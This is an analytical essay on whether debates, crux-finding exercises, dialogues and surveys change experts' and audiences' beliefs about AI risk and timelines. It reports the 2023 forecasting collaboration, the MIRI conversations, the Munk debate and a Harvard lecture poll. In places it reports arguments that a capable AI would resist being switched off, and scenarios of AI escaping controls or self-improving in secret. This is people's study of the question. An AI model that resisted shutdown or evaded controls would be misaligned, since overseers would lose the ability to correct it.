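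He was also cautious because the question had little to do with the main dispute. It mostly tested his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. There was no real trend to extrapolate, and companies had not invested much in it, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas with heavy investment.

They used the question anyway because they had trouble finding a better one. Two people can disagree about how AI development will end and still agree about most of what will happen first. Yudkowsky had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as average programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045,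 but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before then unless the world was about to end.

Even after the result was in, people disagreed about what it meant. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved. On this view, the medal was mostly due to luck in which problems were chosen. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* puts more weight on the method, since general-purpose language models had earned the medal without tools, and treats the result as a sign of large gains to come in other kinds of reasoning. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned that scores can depend heavily on the conditions, such as whether someone picks the best of several attempts.

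Both views could be right, since the problems could have been fairly easy and the method still important, but they would justify quite different changes in belief. Even with a definition of a gold medal agreed beforehand, people disagreed about what winning one was evidence of.

### A crux question that has an answer

The clearest case from the 2023 collaboration is also about mathematics. The organizers asked whether, by 2030, an AI system would be "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. An AI would count as responsible if people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy would decide.

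On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Kai Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, in September. The panel makes the formal ruling, but the answer will almost certainly be "yes".

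The Riemann proof also bears on another question from the collaboration, whether AI could reliably write bug-free programs longer than 10,000 lines before 2030. The proof probably contains more Lean code than humans have ever written, so software must have produced nearly all of it, and several proof-checking programs accepted it. In one sense, that is bug-free code on a huge scale. This is strong evidence for a "yes", but it doesn't quite meet the question's wording, which also requires reliability. One success in a language built for checking proofs does not show that AI can do the same for ordinary software.

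The table shows how each group's median estimate of existential catastrophe would depend on the answers.

| Event before 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of the listed mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.75% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes long, bug-free code | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |

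The skeptics made the better forecast on the mathematics question, judging a solution twice as likely as the concerned group did. So people who are skeptical about catastrophe are not always skeptical about what AI will be able to do. But the superforecasters in the tournament had been far too doubtful about the Olympiad, so the mathematical record as a whole does not show that either group has better judgment.

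The proof should also have changed the dispute very little. If both groups reacted as their medians predicted, the concerned group would now be at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%, which happen to be the same medians at which they finished the project in May 2023. By the participants' own predictions, then, the proof would leave the two groups as far apart as eight weeks of argument did.

Even the small rise among the skeptics may not be real. At least half of those who answered would not have changed their estimates. The figures for "yes" and "no" are separate medians, which can come from different people, so the difference between 0.10% and 0.12% may only reflect whose estimates fell in the middle.

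It is less obvious why a mathematical breakthrough would reassure the concerned group. Participants spent no more than ten minutes on the question, and the direction of the change could be noise. The way they read the question may also explain it. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a person could consider only the effect of the event itself, or could imagine the whole world in which it happens and judge how dangerous that world seems. Most participants apparently did the second, and some may have pictured a 2030 in which AI was doing valuable work for mathematicians and nothing terrible had happened yet.

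If so, their prediction may not apply to a proof in 2026. The question covered any date up to 2030, and an early success leaves less time to make AI safe than a late one. The reader who objected to Christiano's weights similarly argued that a gold medal in 2022 should cause a bigger update than one in 2025.

The coding question makes the predictions even harder to apply. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 25% if AI could reliably write long, bug-free programs and at 16% if it couldn't. The Riemann proof is thus evidence for one event that should lower the group's estimate and another that should raise it. Nobody asked the participants what they would believe if both happened, and averaging the two answers would be a guess.

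### Why expected events can't move skeptics far

The rules of probability limit how much some of these events could have changed the skeptics' minds, because today's estimate must equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1% and the chance of a mathematical breakthrough at 20%. Even if their estimate would fall to zero without the breakthrough, it could rise to at most 0.5% if the breakthrough happened, because 20% of 0.5% is 0.1%.

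Rosenberg and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the whole project. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. Similarly, events that would raise a consistent skeptic's estimate a hundredfold must be ones the skeptic thinks have at most a 1% chance of happening. A list of plausible milestones for the next few years will therefore contain mostly events that the skeptic considers too likely to have that effect.

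A question about whether something will happen by the end of 2030 can be answered "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline, so the questions that events have answered early are all ones where something happened. On the collaboration's best shared crux, the question about dangerous capabilities, Yael and Blake would end up closer only if the answer was "no". Yael could reasonably become a little less worried with each year that passed without a finding of such capabilities, but the full convergence expected from the crux cannot happen before the end of 2030.

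### Asking the same people again

Testing whether people updated as they predicted would require asking them again after the events. The small follow-ups with tournament forecasters in May 2023 and with the conditional-trees superforecasters in early 2024 took place before the Olympiad gold and the proofs of 2026, so they can't be used for this test.

A new survey of the 22 people from the 2023 collaboration would be cheap and could clearly show that a prediction had failed. If the concerned participants who expected a mathematical breakthrough to reassure them are now more worried than before, either other events outweighed it or they misjudged their own reaction. Researchers could ask which, although the participants might not know. Before showing participants their 2023 answers, researchers could also ask how the breakthrough had affected their estimates, so that nobody could repeat the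 old prediction.

The harder problem is that people's estimates may have changed since 2023 whether or not they took part in a crux exercise. Repeated forecasts from a panel that does no such exercise would help show how much they changed. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and planned to survey them about once a month. When a survey repeats a question, the change in answers shows how expert opinion shifts with the news.

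The panel would be an imperfect comparison group for the 2023 collaboration. Most of the collaboration's skeptics were superforecasters, who may react to news differently from specialists, and the panel began two and a half years after the collaboration ended. The panel would be more useful for a new exercise, in which researchers could randomly assign some members to spend several weeks looking for cruxes with an opponent while the others only answered the regular surveys. Both groups would see the same headlines.

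## Dialogues between researchers who disagree

Researchers have also debated AI in public dialogues, without a panel or comparison group and usually without numbers. A dialogue usually involves two or three people who speak only for themselves, and it rarely records what they believed before and after, so it is weaker evidence about changes of belief than the 2023 collaboration. But the transcripts show the reasoning in detail, so readers can see someone propose a crux and follow how the discussion of it develops.

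A dialogue may have no effect, or it may change someone's estimate, narrow the dispute to a more specific claim, or show that the participants agree on policy even though their forecasts still differ.

### Debates that ended where they began

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process they called "foom". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thousands of blog readers followed the debate. Hanson expected gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could pull ahead suddenly.

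Near the end of the series, Hanson published a post called "What Core Argument?", and Yudkowsky followed it with "What I Think, If Not Why". Judging by their titles, which are listed in the contents of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, the two men seem to have still been trying to establish what the argument was. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a rematch in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street and another post by Hanson in 2014, but neither man seems to have changed his views much.

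In *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI that could do most or all human work would cause explosive economic growth, meaning at least ten times the past century's rate of about 2% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu, an AI researcher, gave this a 65% chance, while Clancy, an economist, gave it 10% to 20%.

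Clancy used a simple model in which invention requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced workers retrain for the other half, progress only doubles in speed, however fast the machines are. If machines instead take over 1% of the tasks each year, while every remaining task needs 1% more labor because new ideas are getting harder to find, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%, much as it did in the twentieth century.

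Besiroglu replied that even if a quarter of all tasks were left to people, having about ten times as many "digital workers" could have the same effect as doubling every human input, and that computer chips would make it easy to add that many. He argued that to rule out explosive growth, Clancy would have to show that AI could never do something like 25% of tasks, or that automation would take about a century.

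Clancy's view didn't depend on any such block of tasks, so this wasn't a crux for him. He listed many smaller obstacles, including scarce materials, missing training data, crops that take time to grow, clinical trials and professional licenses, and said that no single one would prevent explosive growth. He was like the person in CFAR's example who has eight partial reasons, none of which is a crux by itself. Besiroglu answered several of the obstacles individually, but this has limited force against an argument about their combined effect.

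Clancy and Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would probably require automation to accelerate or become complete. But Besiroglu ended by recommending a probability between 25% and 75%, a range that includes his own estimate and excludes Clancy's. When Clancy announced the debate in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, he described both positions as they had been at the start. Two years later, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) still saw "no sign of convergence" among economists and AI researchers generally.

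Clancy suggested meeting again when GDP per person has tripled. That would take about 55 years at 2% annual growth and six years at 20%, so how long it takes should settle the argument.

### Arguing about what counts as an argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, hosted a much longer set of conversations from September to November 2021. He debated researchers who were also worried about AI but less pessimistic, including Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah. A reader put the total at 198,846 words. MIRI's summary describes what each person argued and doesn't mention anyone changing an estimate.

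Ngo and Yudkowsky started with "pivotal acts", actions that would stop any later AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky argued that an AI capable of such an act would have to search through possible futures and choose plans that score well, which he called consequentialism. In his view, such a system would be very dangerous by default, because a plan that can overcome all kinds of obstacles will also tend to overcome attempts to switch the system off.

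Ngo doubted that consequentialism was a precise enough concept to support these conclusions. He asked what it had predicted in advance, since a successful prediction would help show that it was more than a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test because he saw the idea as more like probability theory than like Newton's theory of gravity. People don't judge probability theory by whether it can predict an undiscovered planet. By this point, they were arguing about how to judge an abstract theory, and they couldn't have settled that by looking up a fact about AI.

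Ngo reached a similar conclusion. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion that followed, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he wrote that his and Yudkowsky's different attitudes toward abstractions had limited their debate, as in the exchange with Hanson. He expected further debate to run into the same problem. He recommended trying to think within Yudkowsky's worldview for long enough to derive its conclusions independently, in the hope of finding clearer cruxes.

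Shah drafted a newsletter summary of the dispute and asked Ngo and Yudkowsky to check it. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) includes their corrections. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument" because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. He also rejected Shah's statement that catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain an AI's goals, since that wasn't how he thought about the problem. Ngo rejected the term "narrow AI" and said he did not endorse one of the claims Shah had attributed to him. The summary needed these corrections even though all three were specialists who had read the whole debate. In the 2023 collaboration, the two groups summarized each other's views well, but they only had to list the main arguments, which is much easier than reproducing how one person's reasoning fits together.

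The drafts did produce a much narrower statement of the dispute than whether AI will kill everyone. Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI could ever be good enough to help solve alignment while still too weak to be a threat. Shah wished the debate had focused on whether limited AI systems could do better alignment research than people, which he called "a major crux". Yudkowsky answered that any system able to make that much difference would already be dangerous. Shah expected AI to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to real planning, so he thought there might be a useful period in between.

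Other proposed cruxes were less successful. In the LessWrong discussion, someone suggested that much of the disagreement depended on whether civilization is generally competent. One of the researchers answered the questions but said disagreements about how intelligence works seemed far more important. Christiano and Yudkowsky also had trouble finding anything to bet on, and eventually settled for the Mathematical Olympiad.

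Rob Bensinger of MIRI also listed important questions on which the field still disagreed, and the blog New Savanna (2022) reproduced his list. The list begins with how hard alignment is and what kind of difficulty it involves, which was also the first subject of the conversations.

### Three hours on AI timelines

*AI Timelines*, a written dialogue by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues from November 2023, is the clearest example of cruxes failing. The participants discussed when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median estimate of four years, Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40. Oliver Habryka moderated and kept asking which beliefs explained the differences.

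Cotra first suggested in-context learning, an AI's ability to pick up a new skill from examples in its instructions without further training. She pointed out that when GPT-3 impressed people by translating after seeing a few examples, it had already learned both languages and picked up from the examples only that the task was translation. GPT-4 could learn a new game, but it was still far worse at this than at coding. She thought developers could work around the weakness, for instance by having the model write lessons in an external memory, but that this would take more computing power and more tedious engineering.

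Kokotajlo accepted much of this, but GPT-4 already seemed good enough at programming that he could imagine a successor speeding up AI research without learning the way people do. He said he was stuck with a feeling that "we agree qualitatively but disagree quantitatively", and Cotra agreed.

CFAR's procedure would have Cotra and Kokotajlo imagine both possible answers to whether in-context learning would become excellent. If it did, Cotra would expect AI sooner. If it stayed poor, Kokotajlo would still expect AI soon, because he thought the workarounds would be enough. The question therefore wasn't a crux for Kokotajlo, although doubt about in-context learning was a reason for Cotra's later date.

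Habryka then proposed the "compute overhang" as a crux. AI companies could still scale up quickly by spending more on existing chips, but in a few years they would need the whole chip industry to expand. The crux was whether transformative AI would arrive before then. This restated the original disagreement, since Kokotajlo agreed that he and Cotra differed on it but said the reasons were the ones they were already discussing.

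Cotra put the probability of Kokotajlo's scenario at about 25% and he put it at about 50%, which she described as a difference of one bit of evidence. The difference is closer to 1.6 bits, since moving from 25% to 50% takes evidence three times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false. Her point still holds that this much evidence is easy to find somewhere but hard to prove to another person.

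### A shared crux that explained nothing

The most promising candidate for a crux with Erdil was transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to something very different. Cotra's example was the human brain, which evolved for hunting on the savanna but can also run companies. She asked Erdil to imagine an AI trained on other types of video game that became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour. Erdil said seeing this in 2025 would probably move him substantially toward her view. Cotra said strong transfer would move her toward Kokotajlo's view.

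Habryka summarized this as a relevant crux for both Cotra and Erdil. But Cotra leaned slightly against such transfer arriving within the next decade, and Erdil didn't expect it soon either. Their medians were 27 years apart even though they agreed about the supposed crux.

Cotra and Erdil both accepted that if transfer is strong, transformative AI will arrive soon ("if B, then A" in CFAR's notation). Only Erdil came close to accepting that if transfer isn't strong, it won't arrive soon ("if not B, then not A"). Cotra's view didn't depend on strong transfer, because she expected developers to train AI directly on research work. She compared AI's coding skill to a grizzly bear's instinct for catching salmon.

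Their disagreement probably came from Erdil's distrust of arguments with wild conclusions, which he had mentioned in his opening statement. He gave a 50% chance that models based on computing power captured most of what mattered, and said he would have agreed with Cotra if he had been sure that they did. Kokotajlo called Erdil's distrust a poor guide to the truth, admitted that he didn't know how to make progress on the crux, and suggested concentrating on the other forecasting question. The participants spent most of the next three hours on claims that were easier to discuss.

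Near the end, Kokotajlo described six stages leading to superintelligence in late 2026. For each stage, the participants estimated how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if the world reached it.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model that can use a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. A popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
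| 3. A larger model that plays some new games well | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat AI as a coworker; lab researchers' productivity doubles | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After four stages of dramatic progress, Kokotajlo and Erdil would be 60 percentage points apart, up from 44. In log-odds, their gap would grow from 2.8 to 3.0. They would converge only at stage five, when there is almost nothing left to predict.

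Even that convergence depended on the wording. Erdil's 95% surprised another participant, who had expected him to doubt that an AI able to do research could do everything else. Erdil explained that he had taken "doing all the work by itself" to mean running the whole AI company, which he considered nearly the same as AGI. If the AI did only the research, he might update slightly or not at all. The participants did find a narrower question, whether AI could automate AI research while remaining unable to do many other jobs, but they ran out of time soon afterward.

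### What changed later

In comments from around early 2025, all three revisited their forecasts. Cotra's timelines had become "substantially shorter" and were close to those of a commenter called Ryan, who put himself about halfway between her 2023 views and Kokotajlo's. Erdil's median estimate of the time until remote jobs are automated had fallen from 40 years to 30. Kokotajlo still expected AGI in 2027.

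These changes brought the three researchers' estimates closer together in calendar years, but neither Cotra nor Erdil credited an argument from the dialogue. Cotra's main reason was that AI agents had improved on tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. Erdil especially mentioned the growth in AI companies' revenue.

The dialogue may still have helped them interpret the news. Cotra had expected AI assistants that could book flights and do the shopping to arrive before agents that could handle an hour or more of programming. The programming agents came first, which made her more cautious. She told Kokotajlo that her timelines would have matched his if the assistants had arrived too. He thought useful assistants might appear only a year or two before superintelligence, so he learned little from their absence. More than a year after the original conversation, they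 could describe one remaining difference between them precisely.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also found a better crux over dinner, which Kokotajlo described in the comments on *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo has ideas for AI experiments but doesn't write code. He thought that within four years AI would probably be able to replace the engineers he would need, and Erdil thought this would probably take more than 15. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil would move toward Kokotajlo's view if it happened within four years, and Kokotajlo would move toward Erdil's if it didn't. Unlike the transfer question, this is one where they disagree about the answer and either answer would move one of them.

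Kokotajlo's forecasts are a reason for caution about predicted updates. In a later comment, he judged that the world had roughly reached stage four, a few months behind schedule. He had said that his probability of AGI by 2027 would be 70% at stage three and 90% at stage four. In November 2025, when stage three had probably arrived, his median for "strong AGI" was 2030. The delay and a stricter definition could explain some of the difference, but he was clearly less confident than he had predicted he would be.

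### How often double crux works

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often double crux ends in agreement, and full sessions about AI risk are hard to find. The 2021 and 2023 dialogues used its vocabulary and some of its questions but didn't follow CFAR's steps. The closest thing to a test on this subject is the collaboration's 35 or so moderated calls, in which participants looked for cruxes but converged very little afterward.

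Kokotajlo and others have since repeated the scenario exercise several times. He reports that participants found it valuable but got more from having to write out their own median scenario than from the discussion, so later versions mostly dropped the discussion. Ryan, who had heard about these sessions, wasn't sure how much anyone had changed their mind. If most of the benefit comes from writing, having an opponent may matter less than the method implies.

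### Agreement on policy

In April 2025, two widely read works made opposite forecasts. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, described AI rapidly taking over AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised not to find any.

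Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) set out what they agree on, despite their disagreements, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and governments to hire more technical experts. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret burst of self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous.

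This agreement didn't require anyone to change a forecast. Since April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and their coauthor Thomas from 2031 to 2033, but they attributed these changes to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The article also doesn't show that the meetings created the agreement on policy, since the participants may have held these views all along. Still, knowing about the agreement is useful to a legislator who can't wait for the forecasts to converge.

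Some of the agreement is weak because several shared predictions are only that an event is possible or wouldn't be surprising. The two sides agree on safety only up to the point where their forecasts diverge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help manage AI even if alignment is imperfect, while *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people. Shared predictions can also be wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks doubtful after the mathematical proofs of 2026.

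Because the two sides failed to find near-term disagreements, the next few years may also do little to settle the larger dispute. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. But nobody on either side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, so that failure would hardly change the *AI 2027* authors' views. The coauthors said they were working on measurements that would distinguish their two futures earlier.

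### Did readers move?

One defense of these dialogues is that they are mainly for readers. Participants have usually heard the arguments before and have a public position to protect, whereas a reader may be hearing both sides for the first time. Even a failed search for cruxes could help a reader who had assumed one side was simply uninformed.

The evidence that readers changed their beliefs is mostly from comments. The LessWrong curator who featured the 2023 dialogue wrote that, over several years, they had come to expect AI significantly sooner. They attributed much of this change to Cotra's and Kokotajlo's models and outreach, and some to their own use of language models. This is good evidence that Cotra and Kokotajlo influenced a reader, but their influence began well before the dialogue. Ryan also moved toward Kokotajlo's view, citing faster benchmark progress and OpenAI's o3 model as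 the main reasons.

Other readers reported reactions rather than new estimates. After the 2021 conversations, one said they were less sure what "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to accept correction, meant. Another said they were still updating, and that years of reading had left them intensely distrustful of any alignment proposal. A blogger at Econlib who read several hundred pages of debate sided with Hanson against sudden takeoff, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. The blogger remained unpersuaded that it was plausible, which was the one point the debaters agreed on.

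Readers also seem to favor whoever already agrees with them. One commenter on the 2023 dialogue took Kokotajlo's estimate the most seriously, and said their own model of AGI needed even less computing power than his. People who comment are unusual readers, and someone who finished the dialogue without changing their mind has little reason to say so.

MIRI's summary of the 2021 conversations invited readers to publish their own takeaways, including which of their updates were large and which were small. Even a short poll would have been more informative. A website could ask readers to estimate AI risk before and after reading, and give half of them a dialogue and the other half an essay by one of its participants. Comparing the two groups would show whether the exchange adds anything to reading one side alone.

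## Audiences, interviewees and prize judges

Audience members at a debate can change their minds without anyone noticing, which makes them a useful comparison with the participants in the earlier exercises. Researchers interviewed in private are also a useful comparison, as are judges who have promised to reward anyone who persuades them to change their estimates.

### An hour at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

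Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and from people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting what people want. The audience heard these objections from a moderator rather than from an opponent trying to win.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 moved to a higher range of probability, 6 moved to a lower one, and 54 did not move. The mean risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because the median jumps 20 points as soon as it crosses 60%.

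| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

Among people with a little familiarity with the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. The one person who had heard nothing about it also raised theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups had similar estimates before the event, so the newcomers weren't catching up with better-informed people, and they were more worried than the experts by the end of the evening.

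Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. That could be right, but two people are too few to establish a trend. The familiarity groups are also less reliable because people rated their own familiarity, and only after the event. Someone who had just sat through an hour without changing their mind might be more inclined to say they had heard the arguments before.

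Chance is a poor explanation for 29 rises and only 6 falls. Kestin and Soares calculate that this split is 3,734 times more probable if each change has an 83% chance of being upward than if it has a 50% chance. They took the 83% from the same data, which inflates the ratio somewhat, but the imbalance is still hard to dismiss.

The calculation doesn't show whether people were persuaded or just being polite, though, and the speaker and the moderator wrote the paper. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign of real updating. Going along with a confident speaker could produce the same pattern. Nobody surveyed the audience again later.

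The attendees were also unusually worried about AI. Their median estimate was already about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Part of the difference is probably because the Harvard question assumed largely unimpeded AI development. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Afterward, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

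The main results include only about half of the attendees. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced. An audience that started at 5% might have reacted quite differently.

### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, the audience in Toronto heard a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it does not.

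Before the debate, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark and 33% with LeCun and Mitchell. When the organizers asked whether people were prepared to change their minds, 92% said yes, which the moderator called a possible record.

According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post by Karl von Wendt, the voting system apparently broke down during the second vote, at the end of the debate, and the organizers had to collect votes by email. The debate video shows a result of 61% to 39%, a swing of six points toward LeCun and Mitchell. A commenter reports that the organizers later posted an official tally of 64% to 36%.

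Two sources give different figures for the official swing. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists it as three points, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives LeCun and Mitchell a gain of four. Both may be correct because of rounding. If the true shares were 67.4% and 63.6%, for example, they would round to 67% and 64%, which are three points apart, but the actual difference of 3.8 points would round to four.

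The one-point discrepancy matters less than who voted. Nobody outside the organization seems to know how many people answered the email. If 500 randomly chosen attendees had replied, chance could easily have shifted the result by four points, and people who answer such emails are not a random sample. Von Wendt also counted raised hands among the people visible behind the stage and found almost a tie. That would suggest a much larger swing if those people were typical, but they were a small part of the audience, and there is no matching count from before the debate.

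The Munk Debate vote showed a net swing of three points toward LeCun and Mitchell, which doesn't establish that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, as Munk Debates (2023) wrote in a notice about press coverage. The same swing would result if 20% of the audience had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 17% had switched the other way. One commenter on von Wendt's post had agreed with LeCun and Mitchell beforehand but moved toward Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell made only points the commenter already knew and accepted. If that person had voted, the switch would have canceled out somebody else's.

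The debate probably didn't change the audience's overall opinion much, but it may have changed many individual minds. Von Wendt offers several explanations for the swing, which he calls speculative, including that Mitchell's blunt dismissals made LeCun look moderate by comparison. The swing may also be too small to need explaining.

At Harvard, the share of people who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%. Perhaps audiences move toward whoever is speaking, and the effects of two opposing teams of advocates roughly cancel out. This explanation fits both results, but it is little more than a guess because the events were almost three years apart and used different questions.

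### Interviews with AI researchers

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five were recommended. Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes conversations of 40 to 60 minutes about arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and the researcher's opinion of them.

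Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask, "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that, of the 82 who replied, 51% said yes to the first question and 15% to the second. If everyone who didn't reply or didn't get the email is counted as a no, 43% of the original 97 reported a lasting effect and 12% a new action.

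These figures measure something much looser than those from the 2023 collaboration, though they look far more impressive. A researcher could truthfully report a lasting effect after learning what "alignment" means, or after deciding that the arguments for concern were weaker than expected. Gates found that accepting the arguments in the interview did not predict reporting a lasting effect, which would be odd if "lasting effect" mainly meant "became more worried".

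The best predictor was whether the researcher had already reported a change of mind during the interview (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). We would expect this if the interviews really changed beliefs, although people who like to give agreeable answers might say yes both times. The question also came from the interviewer, which makes it slightly awkward to say no.

Politeness is less likely to explain the answers about new actions, because those answers report something the person did. But none of those who reported a new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, which Gates found strange. The new actions may have been small or had little to do with alignment, or people may be bad at predicting what they will do after a conversation.

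Gates thought the interviews might have had more effect on researchers new to AI safety, as the talk did on newcomers at Harvard, but found it hard to tell from the data.

### The Future Fund's prices for changing a probability

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its views on AI. Nick Beckstead announced the competition and published the probabilities that entrants would try to change. These were his own and not necessarily those of the rest of the team.

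| Claim | Beckstead's probability | To win $500,000, move it to | To win $1.5 million, move it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

On the first claim, winning a prize took stronger evidence for raising Beckstead's estimate than for lowering it. To move him from 15% to 7%, an argument had to count as evidence about 2.3 times as probable if there is no catastrophe as if there is one. To move him to 35%, it had to be about three times as probable if there is a catastrophe as if there isn't. For the $1.5 million prize, the ratios were 5.7 for going below 3% and 17 for going above 75%, so an author who thought his estimate was too low needed an argument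 three times as strong to win it.

Even the $500,000 thresholds required large shifts in belief. Excluding the typo, only three of the 22 forecasts in the 2023 collaboration moved that far in eight weeks, and none of those three participants attributed the change to an opponent's argument about AI.

Beckstead saw that people might doubt whether a fund that had spent tens of millions of dollars in this area would admit to a mistake, so he planned to have a panel of superforecasters independently review some of the most popular entries. If the panel thought an essay deserved a large prize that the fund had refused to give it, the fund would pay the author at least $200,000.

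Beckstead also asked readers to predict why the competition might fail. One said they felt stuck because they didn't know his cruxes. This reader had started writing a case for higher risk, but assumed that Beckstead had read the same arguments and must disagree because of some other belief. Beckstead pointed to Joe Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate of the risk and said he would probably update if someone convinced him that the probabilities of its premises should be much higher or lower. That narrowed the search to a handful of premises, but he didn't say which one he was least sure of.

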